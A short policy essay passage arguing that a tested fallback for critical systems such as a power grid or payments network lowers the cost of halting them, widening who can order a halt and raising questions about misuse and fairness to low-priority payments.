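A tested fallback lowers the threshold for a halt and changes who can reasonably order one. Suppose an engineer can switch the grid to simple controls for half an hour at a cost of $2 million. If forty engineers have this power and each uses it needlessly once every two years, their mistakes cost $40 million a year. A country might accept that in return for an early response to real faults. If each switch cost $6 billion, the country could not safely let any engineer act alone.

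The payments operator could also disconnect from a system it distrusted without waiting for the developer or the government, and wages would still arrive. A foreign government that threatened to switch the system off would have less leverage. The developer could report a serious fault without expecting its customers to collapse, so it would have one less reason to keep quiet.

When a system is easier to halt, an official can more easily order a halt for a bad reason and defend it by pointing out that the urgent payments still work. People whose payments rank low would bear most of the harm, and they may be too few to attract attention. A good fallback makes it safer to let an engineer act first, but whoever keeps the system off for longer still has to justify it to the people whose payments rank lowest.
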